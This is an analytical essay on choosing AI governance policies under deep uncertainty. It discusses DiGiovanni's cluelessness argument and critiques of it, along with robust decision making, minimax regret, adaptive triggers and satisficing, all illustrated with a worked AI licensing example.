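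DiGiovanni answers that these people had only coarse awareness. They knew warnings could backfire but gave the danger too little weight because they had not imagined the specific pathways. He also rejects West's standard for a clear case, arguing that a new consideration that turns a very uncertain positive estimate into a very uncertain negative one still suggests the first estimate was not robust.

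Another participant in the session thinks a few decades are too short a test and gives gunpowder as an example. The alchemists who developed it were looking for a way to live forever and could hardly have imagined modern warfare. West replies that studies of how long historical effects last generally find weaker effects than such stories suggest, but he accepts that the lack of clear reversals so far does not rule out future ones.

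For a modeller, the disagreement is about whether past mistakes came from parametric or structural uncertainty. If West is right, the harmful pathway was usually already in the diagram with the wrong number attached, and a wide enough range for that number would have shown that the effect could be harmful. The pathway was drawn too vaguely for any number to mean much if DiGiovanni is right. West's examples are good evidence that effective altruists anticipated more than DiGiovanni's argument suggests. They are weaker evidence about AI policy, because a small community's record over about fifteen years cannot show how many surprises a rapid AI takeoff would bring.

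### Other ways to compare the options

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, with prizes from Macroscopic Ventures, according to PhilEvents' *CFP*. In *Results*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report 76 entries. The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni. They gave prizes to three essays but withheld a further award of up to $50,000 because none had significantly changed their minds. Their decision is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni wrote it and another judge had defended a similar conclusion.

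The winning essayists mostly accept imprecise probabilities and look for a better way to choose. Elliott Thornley, who won first prize, shows that even a strict imprecise approach can rule out some options. To illustrate his argument with the licensing example, suppose the government could also adopt a voluntary code whose risk is always one point above the average of the risks with and without a licence.

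| Option | Risk if *r* = 0.10 | Risk if *r* = 0.357 | Risk if *r* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Licence | 14.8% | 22% | 28.8% |
| Voluntary code | 19.4% | 23% | 26.4% |
| Coin toss between licence and no licence | 18.4% | 22% | 25.4% |

The maximality rule does not rank the code below the licence or below no licence, because the code is better than each at some values of *r*. But the code is never the best of the three, and a coin toss between the other two has a lower expected risk than the code at every value of *r*. The government therefore has a reason to reject the code, even though it cannot rank the licence against no licence.

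Thornley suggests excluding options like the code and choosing one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution. The judges liked the argument, but one objected that being best under a single distribution is very weak support. Working for a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one distribution and terrible under another, where the best choice is to leave and campaign for a pause. The judge also doubted that people could reliably identify which options to exclude. In the licensing example, the licence and no licence both pass Thornley's test, so the government still has to choose between them.

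Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objects that the maximality rule changes its answer too abruptly. A single dissenting distribution can turn a clear preference into no preference at all. He would measure preference by degree, and one of his proposed formulas is:

Degree of preference = difference between the midpoints of the two ranges ÷ sum of their half-widths

The table applies the formula to the licence. A positive figure counts in favour of the licence, and a figure above 1 means the two ranges do not overlap.

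| Range for *r* | Risk with the licence | Maximality rule | Degree of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.35 | 14.8% to 21.8% | licence is better | 1.06 |
| 0.10 to 0.37 | 14.8% to 22.4% | no ranking | 0.90 |
| 0.10 to 0.60 | 14.8% to 28.8% | no ranking | 0.03 |
| 0.10 to 0.62 | 14.8% to 29.4% | no ranking | −0.01 |

Between the first two rows, a tiny change in the range removes the maximality rule's ranking but hardly affects Vinding's measure. According to Aldred and Tremlett, one judge worried that the boundaries of the set are too vague for people to calculate even a degree of preference. This vagueness matters because a tiny extension of the range changes the sign between the last two rows, as it did in the expected-value calculation. Vinding's measure still shows that the case is nearly even. The maximality rule does not show this, because it treats the last three rows alike.

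A simpler proposal is to compare the worst cases. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, another entry, argues that this comparison often gives an answer when the maximality rule doesn't. For the licence, the comparison favours doing nothing, since the worst risk is 28.8 percent with the licence and 22 percent without it. But this result depends entirely on the most pessimistic value of *r*, and how much the licence might help has no effect on it. For an AI pause, the entry finds a tie because the two worst cases seem equally severe.

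Some critics reject any rule that leaves options unranked, because people who follow it can trade their way to a worse position. For example, a government could replace the improved licence with no licence, since it ranks neither above the other, and later replace no licence with the original licence, which it considers worse than the improved one. Gustafsson (2022) develops this kind of *money pump* argument. DiGiovanni answers that the argument depends on a principle called decision-tree separability, roughly that a choice should not depend on options the chooser has already passed up. A government that remembers the improved licence can refuse the second trade, which seems rational. But governments often lack the institutional memory this requires.

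Vinding advises doing research to refine the estimates and building up flexible resources. The licensing example supports the advice on research. If the government could learn *r* before deciding, without any drawback, its risk would never exceed 22 percent and could be as low as 14.8 percent. Under every distribution in the set, it would do at least as well as if it chose either policy now. DiGiovanni is more doubtful, because research could lead someone to attempt an intervention worse than what they would otherwise have done. That is possible, but without a specific reason to expect it from a study of how rivals respond to licences, it looks more like simple cluelessness than complex cluelessness.

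### Bracketing

*Bracketing* sets aside the effects a person is clueless about and bases the choice on the rest. Someone may have no idea how a donation to a malaria charity affects the distant future but be confident that it saves children now. If the distant effects give her no reason either way, saving children is still a reason to donate. This differs from assuming that the distant effects cancel out, because she makes no claim about their average.

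Bracketing requires the donor to decide how to group the effects, which is difficult. DiGiovanni points out that she could instead be confident that her gift makes a particular wonderful future less likely, by raising the risk of extinction in some way, and clueless about everything else. If she bracketed "everything else", she would then conclude that she should not donate. Without a principled way to group the effects, bracketing can support either choice.

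One principled way is to ask how the act affects each person. The other essay in joint second place, written under the name Impartial Partially, defends this *bottom-up* approach, which collects a verdict for each person and ignores those about whom the chooser is clueless. The *top-down* alternative considers groups of people and follows the largest group that has a clear verdict.

An invented example shows how they differ. A policy is certain to take 1 unit of welfare from one person. It also gives 10 units to one of two towns and takes 5 from the other, but nobody has any idea which town will gain. The total effect is certainly +4, so the top-down approach recommends the policy. The bottom-up approach rejects it, because the chooser is clueless about the effect on each town and the only clear effect is the one person's loss. DiGiovanni thinks the essay's reasoning moves him towards the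 bottom-up approach, since altruistic reasons come from individuals. But most safety policies protect people whom nobody can name in advance, so it seems hard for a government to defend ignoring a certain net gain because its beneficiaries are unknown.

Aldred and Tremlett quote another judge's doubt about what counts as the same person. In the essay's example, if the chooser invents a name for whoever would have a welfare of 20 under one option, the other option is guaranteed to be worse for the person with that name. The verdict may depend on how the chooser identifies people. DiGiovanni also doubts that any well-motivated version would give practical guidance. A malaria donation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, so even person-by-person verdicts would conflict, with no clear way to balance them.

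### What the argument reaches

On DiGiovanni's view, total consequences give no guidance, but a person still has reasons to be honest, keep promises and care for those close to her. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* quotes a judge's warning that this cannot be the whole answer. Any plausible moral view needs some limited concern for consequences, such as a preference for saving two drowning children over one, and must explain why that concern does not bring cluelessness back.

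The cluelessness argument could change what a government should do, even though it doesn't show that doing nothing has better consequences. A licence costs money and restricts what people may build, and a pause does both to a greater extent. If total consequences gave a government no reason for either policy, the expense and the restrictions would still be reasons against both. Some readers of DiGiovanni's summary think the argument makes no practical difference. They reason that if they are clueless, no act is better than another, so they may as well do whatever would be best if they were not. This reasoning works only when nothing else counts against the act.

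The argument is strongest when the aim is to improve total welfare over the whole future, but few regulators have that aim. Suppose the law requires a regulator to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years. She does not have to decide whether a future run by people would be better than one run by rogue AI, because the law already classifies an AI takeover as a harm, so the reversal in the first row of DiGiovanni's table disappears. She also does not have to consider how her decision affects civilisations millions of years from now.

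She still has to know whether her policy makes a catastrophe less likely, as the second row asks. DiGiovanni thinks a rapid AI takeoff would be so unfamiliar that people could not trust their judgement about this either. But his own conditions for trusting judgement suggest that the answer depends on the policy, since they require people to understand the mechanisms and have a record of success in similar cases. A regulator who sets a minimum safety standard for medical software can compare products before and after the rule, and similar rules exist in other industries. She would have much less evidence if she had to decide whether to pause AI development in the middle of a takeoff.

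This kind of cluelessness may also be temporary. In the question session, DiGiovanni attributes most of the problem to the lack of a good enough theory, though he thinks the standard for such a theory is very high and some information may be permanently out of reach. He guesses that people are getting slightly better at predicting long-term outcomes.

A narrow mandate can also hide a harm. If the regulator had to consider only accidents caused by domestic developers, a licence would always look good, because accidents caused by the careless rival abroad would not count. Excluding the rival would remove a question that she could at least investigate, and whether the licence helps or harms depends on the answer. Limiting her horizon to ten years, by contrast, removes questions that nobody can answer.

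## Methods for choosing policies that hold up across many futures

A regulator who looks only ten years ahead still doesn't know how much a licence would help a careless rival. In the licensing example, informed people could defend any estimate from 10 to 60 percent for the chance that the rival would be ahead. The licence helps if the chance is near the low end and harms if it is near the high end. The regulator could pay for research to narrow the range, or she could accept it and look for a policy that does reasonably well across all of it. Analysts have developed several methods for finding such policies, mostly while advising on water supply, flood protection, energy and defence.

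### Robust Decision Making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed *Robust Decision Making* (RDM) around 2000. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes RDM's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. In a conventional analysis, experts agree on a forecast and choose the policy that suits it best. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) warns that this leads to gridlock when people argue about the forecast, and to overconfidence when they trust one that turns out to be wrong. RDM analysts instead begin with a proposed policy and look for the futures in which it would fail.

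The people involved start by framing the decision. Reddel's *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction for policy researchers, sets out four things they have to list: the uncertainties they cannot control, the actions they can take, the relationships that link actions to results, and the measures of success. In the licensing example, the uncertainties are *r*, the chance that the rival is ahead under licensing, and the leader's risk under licensing. The action is the licence, the relationships are the arrows and tables of the influence diagram, and the measure of success is the risk of catastrophe. People need to agree only on which values of *r* are plausible enough to test, not on how likely each value is.

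Analysts then run the model for hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain inputs. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), a philosophical assessment of RDM, describes an early study of climate policy by Robalino and Lempert. The study compared carbon taxes, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, and a mixture of the two in 1,611 possible futures, which a search algorithm had picked to represent a much larger number.

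The next step is *scenario discovery*, in which analysts look for the conditions that separate the runs where a policy fails from the rest. They often use the *patient rule induction method* (PRIM), an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. It cuts a thin slice, perhaps 5 percent of the runs, off whichever side leaves the highest share of failures in the box, and repeats this until the box reaches the minimum size the analyst allows. The method is "patient" because it makes small cuts, which limits the damage from a bad one. The final box gives a rule, such as "the licence fails when *r* is above 0.35".

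Analysts judge a box by its *density*, the share of its runs that are failures, and its *coverage*, the share of all failures that it contains. The table shows several boxes for the licence, where a failure is any run in which the licence raises the risk of catastrophe. As in the earlier uncertainty analysis, *r* is spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.60 and the leader's risk is 0.08, 0.12 or 0.16.

| Box | Share of runs inside | Density | Coverage |
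|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| *r* above 0.30 | 60% | 78% | 93% |
| *r* above 0.35 | 50% | 87% | 87% |
| *r* above 0.40 | 40% | 94% | 74% |
| *r* above 0.45 | 30% | 100% | 60% |

The 0.35 rule is a reasonable compromise, close to the break-even value of 0.357 that anyone could calculate from the formula. Scenario discovery is more useful in models with dozens of inputs, where nobody can draw the break-even curve and failure may require several conditions at once.

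Analysts use the rule to revise the policy. Keeping the rival's chance below 35 percent would remove most of the licence's failures, so they would look for a change that does this. They then compare the old and new policies, and at this stage they can use probabilities. Suppose the rival's chance under licensing is either 20 or 50 percent, and the leader's risk is 12 percent. The plain licence is better than no licence if the probability of the higher value is below about 52 percent. Finally, analysts search for futures outside their sample that would change the conclusion, and return to an earlier step if they find any.

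### A water plan and an insurance law

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, and it did not account for climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 cases that covered different climates, costs and levels of success in carrying out the plan. The agency counted a case as a failure if water supply and shortages together cost at least 20 percent more than its best estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of the 200 cases.

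According to Lempert and colleagues, scenario discovery traced the failures to a combination of three conditions: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, a drop of at least 3 percent in the share that seeps into the aquifers, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water. The plan should do reasonably well unless all three occur. An analyst who changed one input at a time could easily have missed the combination.

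RAND then tried versions of the plan in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and take further action if the gap grew too large. This change alone cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose this version and added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which brought the number down to 25. It could have removed almost all the failures by making every improvement on its list at once, but that would have been harder to carry out.

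RAND also used RDM on a dispute about whether a law would cost or save taxpayers money. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress passed a law promising to pay part of insurers' losses from very large attacks. In 2007, Congress had to decide whether to renew it. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that without it, Congress would give nothing to uninsured owners after an attack.

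RAND ran its model over thousands of combinations of 17 parameters, including the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover, from none to all. That share and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses affected the results most. The law saved taxpayers money under a very wide range of assumptions. The two agencies had assumed that Congress would cover no uninsured losses, which had the same effect as leaving an arrow out of the licensing diagram. Assuming almost any compensation would have reversed their conclusion. Congress renewed the law, and Lempert and colleagues say that the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but they work in this field themselves. Neither case shows that the decision turned out well, and the fall from 120 failures to 25 was a result in the model.

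### Minimax regret

RDM leaves the final choice to decision makers. *Minimax regret* is a rule for making that choice without probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is how much worse it does there than the best available policy for that future. The decision maker finds each policy's largest regret across the futures and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes the rule as a way to find climate policies that are least sensitive to wrong assumptions, although ordinary sensitivity analysis is still the most common response to deep uncertainty.

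In the licensing example, with the leader's risk at 0.12, the licence has its largest regret when *r* is 0.60. The risk is then 0.288 with the licence and 0.22 without it, a regret of 0.068. Doing nothing has its largest regret, 0.072, when *r* is 0.10, because the licence would have reduced the risk from 0.22 to 0.148. The licence is therefore the better choice under the rule, but by less than half a percentage point.

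The rule would favour doing nothing if the range for *r* ended above 0.614 instead of at 0.60, or if it began at 0.12 instead of 0.10. The government no longer has to say how likely each value of *r* is, but the recommendation is as fragile as before and now depends on where the range begins and ends. Because the risk under licensing is linear in *r*, the rule gives the same answer here as an average that treats every value of *r* as equally likely, and both reverse at the same upper limit.

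*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), on choosing treatments from incomplete data, gives a general version of the result. When a treatment might help or harm and the decision maker has to choose yes or no, she should add the best possible effect to the worst, ignore the values in between, and treat if the sum is positive. She can do better by randomising. If the government adopted the licence with a probability of 51 percent, its largest expected regret would be about 0.035, half that of adopting or rejecting it outright, but few governments would decide a national law at random.

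Because only the extremes count, minimax regret can lead to bad choices when people know something about likelihood. Suppose *r* has a 99 percent chance of being 0.10 and a 1 percent chance of being 0.62. The licence would cut the expected risk from 22 percent to about 15 percent. Under minimax regret, the government should still do nothing, because the licence's regret at 0.62 is slightly larger than the regret of doing nothing at 0.10. Supporters of RDM would answer that this is no longer deep uncertainty, and Mogensen and Thorstad quote supporters as accepting expected value when risks are well defined. But most real cases fall between a known probability and complete ignorance, and a government that knows high values of *r* are unlikely should use that knowledge even if it can't put a number on it.

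Regret can also compare policies across models with different structures. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the best climate policy for each of several versions of a model, calculates how much regret it would cause in the others, and picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A government could do the same with the two licensing diagrams. Doing nothing has a regret of 7.2 points in the diagram without an arrow to the race, and the licence has a regret of 4 points in the one where licensing raises *r* to 0.50. The rule favours the licence without weighting the diagrams, though equal weights would give the same answer. A government with good reason to think the second diagram much more likely should not treat them equally.

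### Signposts and triggers

The water agency's largest improvement came from agreeing in advance to change its plan. In an *adaptive plan*, a *signpost* is something people monitor, such as the gap between supply and demand, and a *trigger* is the value at which they take a prepared action. Planners choose signposts by looking for assumptions that would cause the plan to fail if they were false. In the licensing example, the plan depends on the rival staying behind.

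An invented adaptive licence shows what this could achieve. The regulator tracks how far the rival is behind the leader. If the gap falls to a set level, she approves the leader's models faster, and this keeps the rival's chance of being ahead from rising above 0.30. The prospect of easier approval makes the leader a little less careful, so its risk is 0.13 instead of 0.12. The total risk is:

0.13 + 0.27 × (*r* or 0.30, whichever is lower)

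| Rival's chance under the plain licence (*r*) | Risk with no licence | Risk with the plain licence | Risk with the adaptive licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.220 | 0.148 | 0.157 |
| 0.30 | 0.220 | 0.204 | 0.211 |
| 0.45 | 0.220 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| 0.60 | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.211 |
| Largest regret | 0.072 | 0.077 | 0.009 |

The adaptive licence is safer than no licence at every value of *r* in the range. Its largest regret is only 0.009, which comes from the leader's slightly lower safety when the rival turns out to be no threat. A government that could not tell whether to require the plain licence could adopt this one with much more confidence.

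It could do so only if the trigger worked, and the margin for error is small. If the trigger held the rival's chance only to 0.35, the total risk would be 0.2245 and the licence would again do harm. If it held the chance to 0.30 but the leader's risk was 0.15 instead of 0.13, the total risk would be 0.225. And if *r* would otherwise be 0.60, doing nothing becomes safer once the trigger fails more than about one time in nine.

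The regulator also has to be able to observe the signpost. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months. If she set the trigger at a five-month lead, the actual lead might already be below it or might still be three months above it. Developers and governments have reasons to hide how advanced their systems are, so she may learn that the gap has closed only when it is too late to respond. Setting the trigger at a larger lead allows for this but produces more false alarms. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and lead to pressure for weaker standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. Monitoring also needs steady funding, or it shrinks to an occasional check that gives no early warning.

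A clear signal helps only if people act on it. AI companies already have triggers in their safety policies, and Mengesha says they have firmly committed to holding back a model that lacks the required safeguards. But Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development in such cases and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition could create similar pressure to ignore the trigger in the licensing example, and a legislature could reduce that pressure by writing the response into law.

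### Looking for a policy that is good enough

To *satisfice* is to accept an option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best one. Analysts using RDM often favour the policy that meets the standard in the most futures, an approach Mogensen and Thorstad discuss as *robust satisficing*. In *info-gap analysis*, a related method developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, the analyst starts from a best estimate and works out how wrong it could be before each policy misses the standard. She then chooses the policy that tolerates the largest error.

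The standard for a licence could be a maximum risk of catastrophe. The table shows the share of the range for *r* in which each option meets that standard.

| Highest acceptable risk | No licence | Plain licence | Adaptive licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 73% | 100% |
| 21.5% | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 37% | 32% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a limit of 20 percent, the plain licence is the most robust choice. An info-gap analysis gives the same result if the best estimate of *r* is 0.20, because the plain licence meets the limit until *r* reaches 0.286 and the adaptive one only until it reaches 0.259. With a limit of 21.5 percent, the adaptive licence is far better. No option meets the limit of 10 percent, so the government gets no advice, even though the options still differ. Someone therefore has to justify the choice of limit, since a small change in it can reverse the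 recommendation as easily as a change in *r* can.

The first row shows a further problem with satisficing. The no-licence option and the adaptive licence both meet the limit in every future, so a government that only satisfices could choose either, even though the adaptive licence is always safer. Mogensen and Thorstad worry about this and suggest treating the standard as a minimum requirement and ruling out inferior options separately. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, rule out inferior options first. They say there is near consensus that a decision maker should discard any option that another option matches in every possible state and beats in at least one. There is no such agreement about how to choose among the remaining options.

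Analysts who use RDM usually judge a policy by its regret, and accept it if it is not much worse than the best available one. Mogensen and Thorstad object that the verdict on a policy then depends on which other policies are available. For example, when the only choices were the plain licence and doing nothing, the plain licence had the smaller maximum regret, 0.068 against 0.072. Adding the adaptive licence raises the plain licence's maximum regret to 0.077, because the adaptive licence would give a risk of 0.211 when *r* is 0.60. Doing nothing now ranks above the plain licence, though neither policy has changed. If the legislature then rejected the adaptive licence, the ranking would change back.

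They prefer a fixed standard, for which this cannot happen. They add that an outcome can be catastrophic even when no better one was possible, such as a runaway greenhouse effect that nobody could have prevented and that made the Earth uninhabitable. Their argument is persuasive for a regulator whose job is to keep risk below some level. It is less helpful when no available policy can reach that level, which could be the case for AI. She can then at least use regret to find the best of the bad options.

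Mogensen and Thorstad use voting theory to argue for satisficing, treating each plausible probability distribution as a voter. Suppose 60 percent of the voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If someone splits the mixture into two versions with different subsidies, each may get 30 percent, and the tax wins. This cannot easily happen if voters approve every option they find acceptable, which is how robust satisficing works with a fixed standard. Policies are easy to split, since a licence can have any number of versions. However, they accept that some other voting method might do better still, and consider this the strongest obstacle to justifying the combination of robustness and satisficing.

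### Counting futures

Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that counting futures reintroduces probabilities into robust decision making (RDM), which its supporters say does not need a single probability distribution. An analyst has to count futures to say that a policy succeeds in most of them. If each of 200 cases counts equally, the analyst is treating them much as if they were equally likely.

The count of harmful cases also depends on how the analyst spaces them, even if the model stays the same. With the leader's risk at 0.12, the plain licence does harm when *r*, the probability that the rival is ahead, is above 0.357. If she spaces her cases evenly in *r* between 0.10 and 0.60, the licence does harm in 49 percent of them. If she spaces them evenly in the odds instead, from 9 to 1 against to 3 to 2 on, it does harm in 68 percent, although the range and the break-even point are the same. Without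 some view about likelihood, she has no reason to prefer one spacing to the other.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider a reply for analysts who count probability distributions instead of futures. On one view of imprecise probabilities, no distribution in the set is the correct one, so the share that favours a policy is not the probability that the policy is right. They are unsure how convincing this reply is, and it cannot help an analyst who counts futures, because exactly one future will happen. The safest course is to report the rule from scenario discovery, such as "the licence fails when *r* is above 0.35", because the break-even point behind it does not depend on how the analyst spaces the cases. Percentages of cases need the same caution as the uncertainty analyses of the licence, because both rest on the assumption that all values of *r* are equally likely.

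They also ask what evidence shows that robust satisficing works. If it is a practical method, its track record should show whether people who use it make better decisions than others. In 2020 they thought the methods were too new to have a track record, partly because the policies concerned will take so long to play out. Until that evidence exists, the case for robust satisficing depends on whether its principles seem reasonable. The water plan shows that RDM can help planners find a weakness and a way to repair it, which is useful whatever the answer to the philosophical question.

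### Futures outside the model

Dominitz and Manski note that a decision maker has to specify the possible states of the world in advance, so decision theory covers "known unknowns" but not unknown unknowns. This limits every method in this section. For example, all of them would make the licence look extremely robust in the diagram that has no arrow to the race.

Robust decision making (RDM) gives some protection against overlooked pathways because it involves people who disagree. An opponent of licensing would insist on adding the missing causal link to the model, and a supporter might add that the rival could copy the leader's safety methods. The model would still omit any pathway that none of the participants had thought of.

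Adaptive plans can help even when a model leaves out a cause of harm, provided the signpost they monitor is an outcome rather than a cause. The water agency monitors the gap between supply and demand, so it would notice a shortage even if its model had left out the cause. Similarly, a regulator could review a licence whenever serious AI incidents became more frequent, even without knowing why. This works only if smaller accidents come before the catastrophe and leave the regulator enough time to respond. For a danger that arrives without warning, the regulator has to work out beforehand how it could happen.

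### How far these methods have reached AI

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that applies the whole RDM process to an AI policy. Reddel lists AI governance among the most relevant uses but presents no model of it. A 2026 proposal to build exploratory modelling software for AI think tanks reports that its writer had seen no computational exploratory modelling in the field. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes a general case for using several models and for developing robust policies with the public, at a time when Lempert thinks some transformation of society is inevitable.

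Other recent work applies parts of the approach to AI without simulating a policy. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would state what they would do in a given crisis, at what threshold and with what resources, so that they could find gaps and conflicts beforehand. A company might have to post a bond and forfeit it if it failed to act when its own threshold was met. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends RDM for deciding which emergency capabilities a government should build. It favours capabilities that are useful in many futures, along with cheap protection against the worst ones, and advises governments to revise the list when conditions pass agreed signposts.

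Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, and keeping its options open. They present this as an alternative to both winning the AI race and slowing it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly holds that public institutions cannot base their plans on a single forecast of progress to 2030. These principles are sensible, but a policy that is flexible in principle can still do harm under conditions nobody has tested.

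Some AI governance models contain guarantees that hold across many possibilities. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case outcome whatever the company knows, and Gan's learn-then-replay policy works whenever research productivity is above a minimum level. Each is a mathematical result within a single model, so neither replaces a search for the conditions under which the policy would fail.

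Gan's model of a pause would be a good place to start such a search. An analyst could add a rival that might take the lead and simultaneously vary the productivity of safety research, the length of the takeoff and the share of danger that accrues with time. Scenario discovery could then identify the combinations that make a pause harmful. Reddel warns that large simulations can take weeks or longer to run and can overwhelm the officials they are meant to help, but a model as small as Gan's should avoid both problems.

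The relationships in the model would be harder to defend than those in RAND's water studies, because AI modellers have no equivalent of hydrology to draw on. Reddel goes too far in calling expected-utility reasoning "virtually useless" under deep uncertainty, since RDM needs the same relationships and produces equally misleading results when they are wrong. A government that wants an adaptive licence could begin by regularly measuring the gap between the leader and its rivals for a year or two before the law takes effect. It would then know whether it can measure the gap well enough to rely on it as a signpost.
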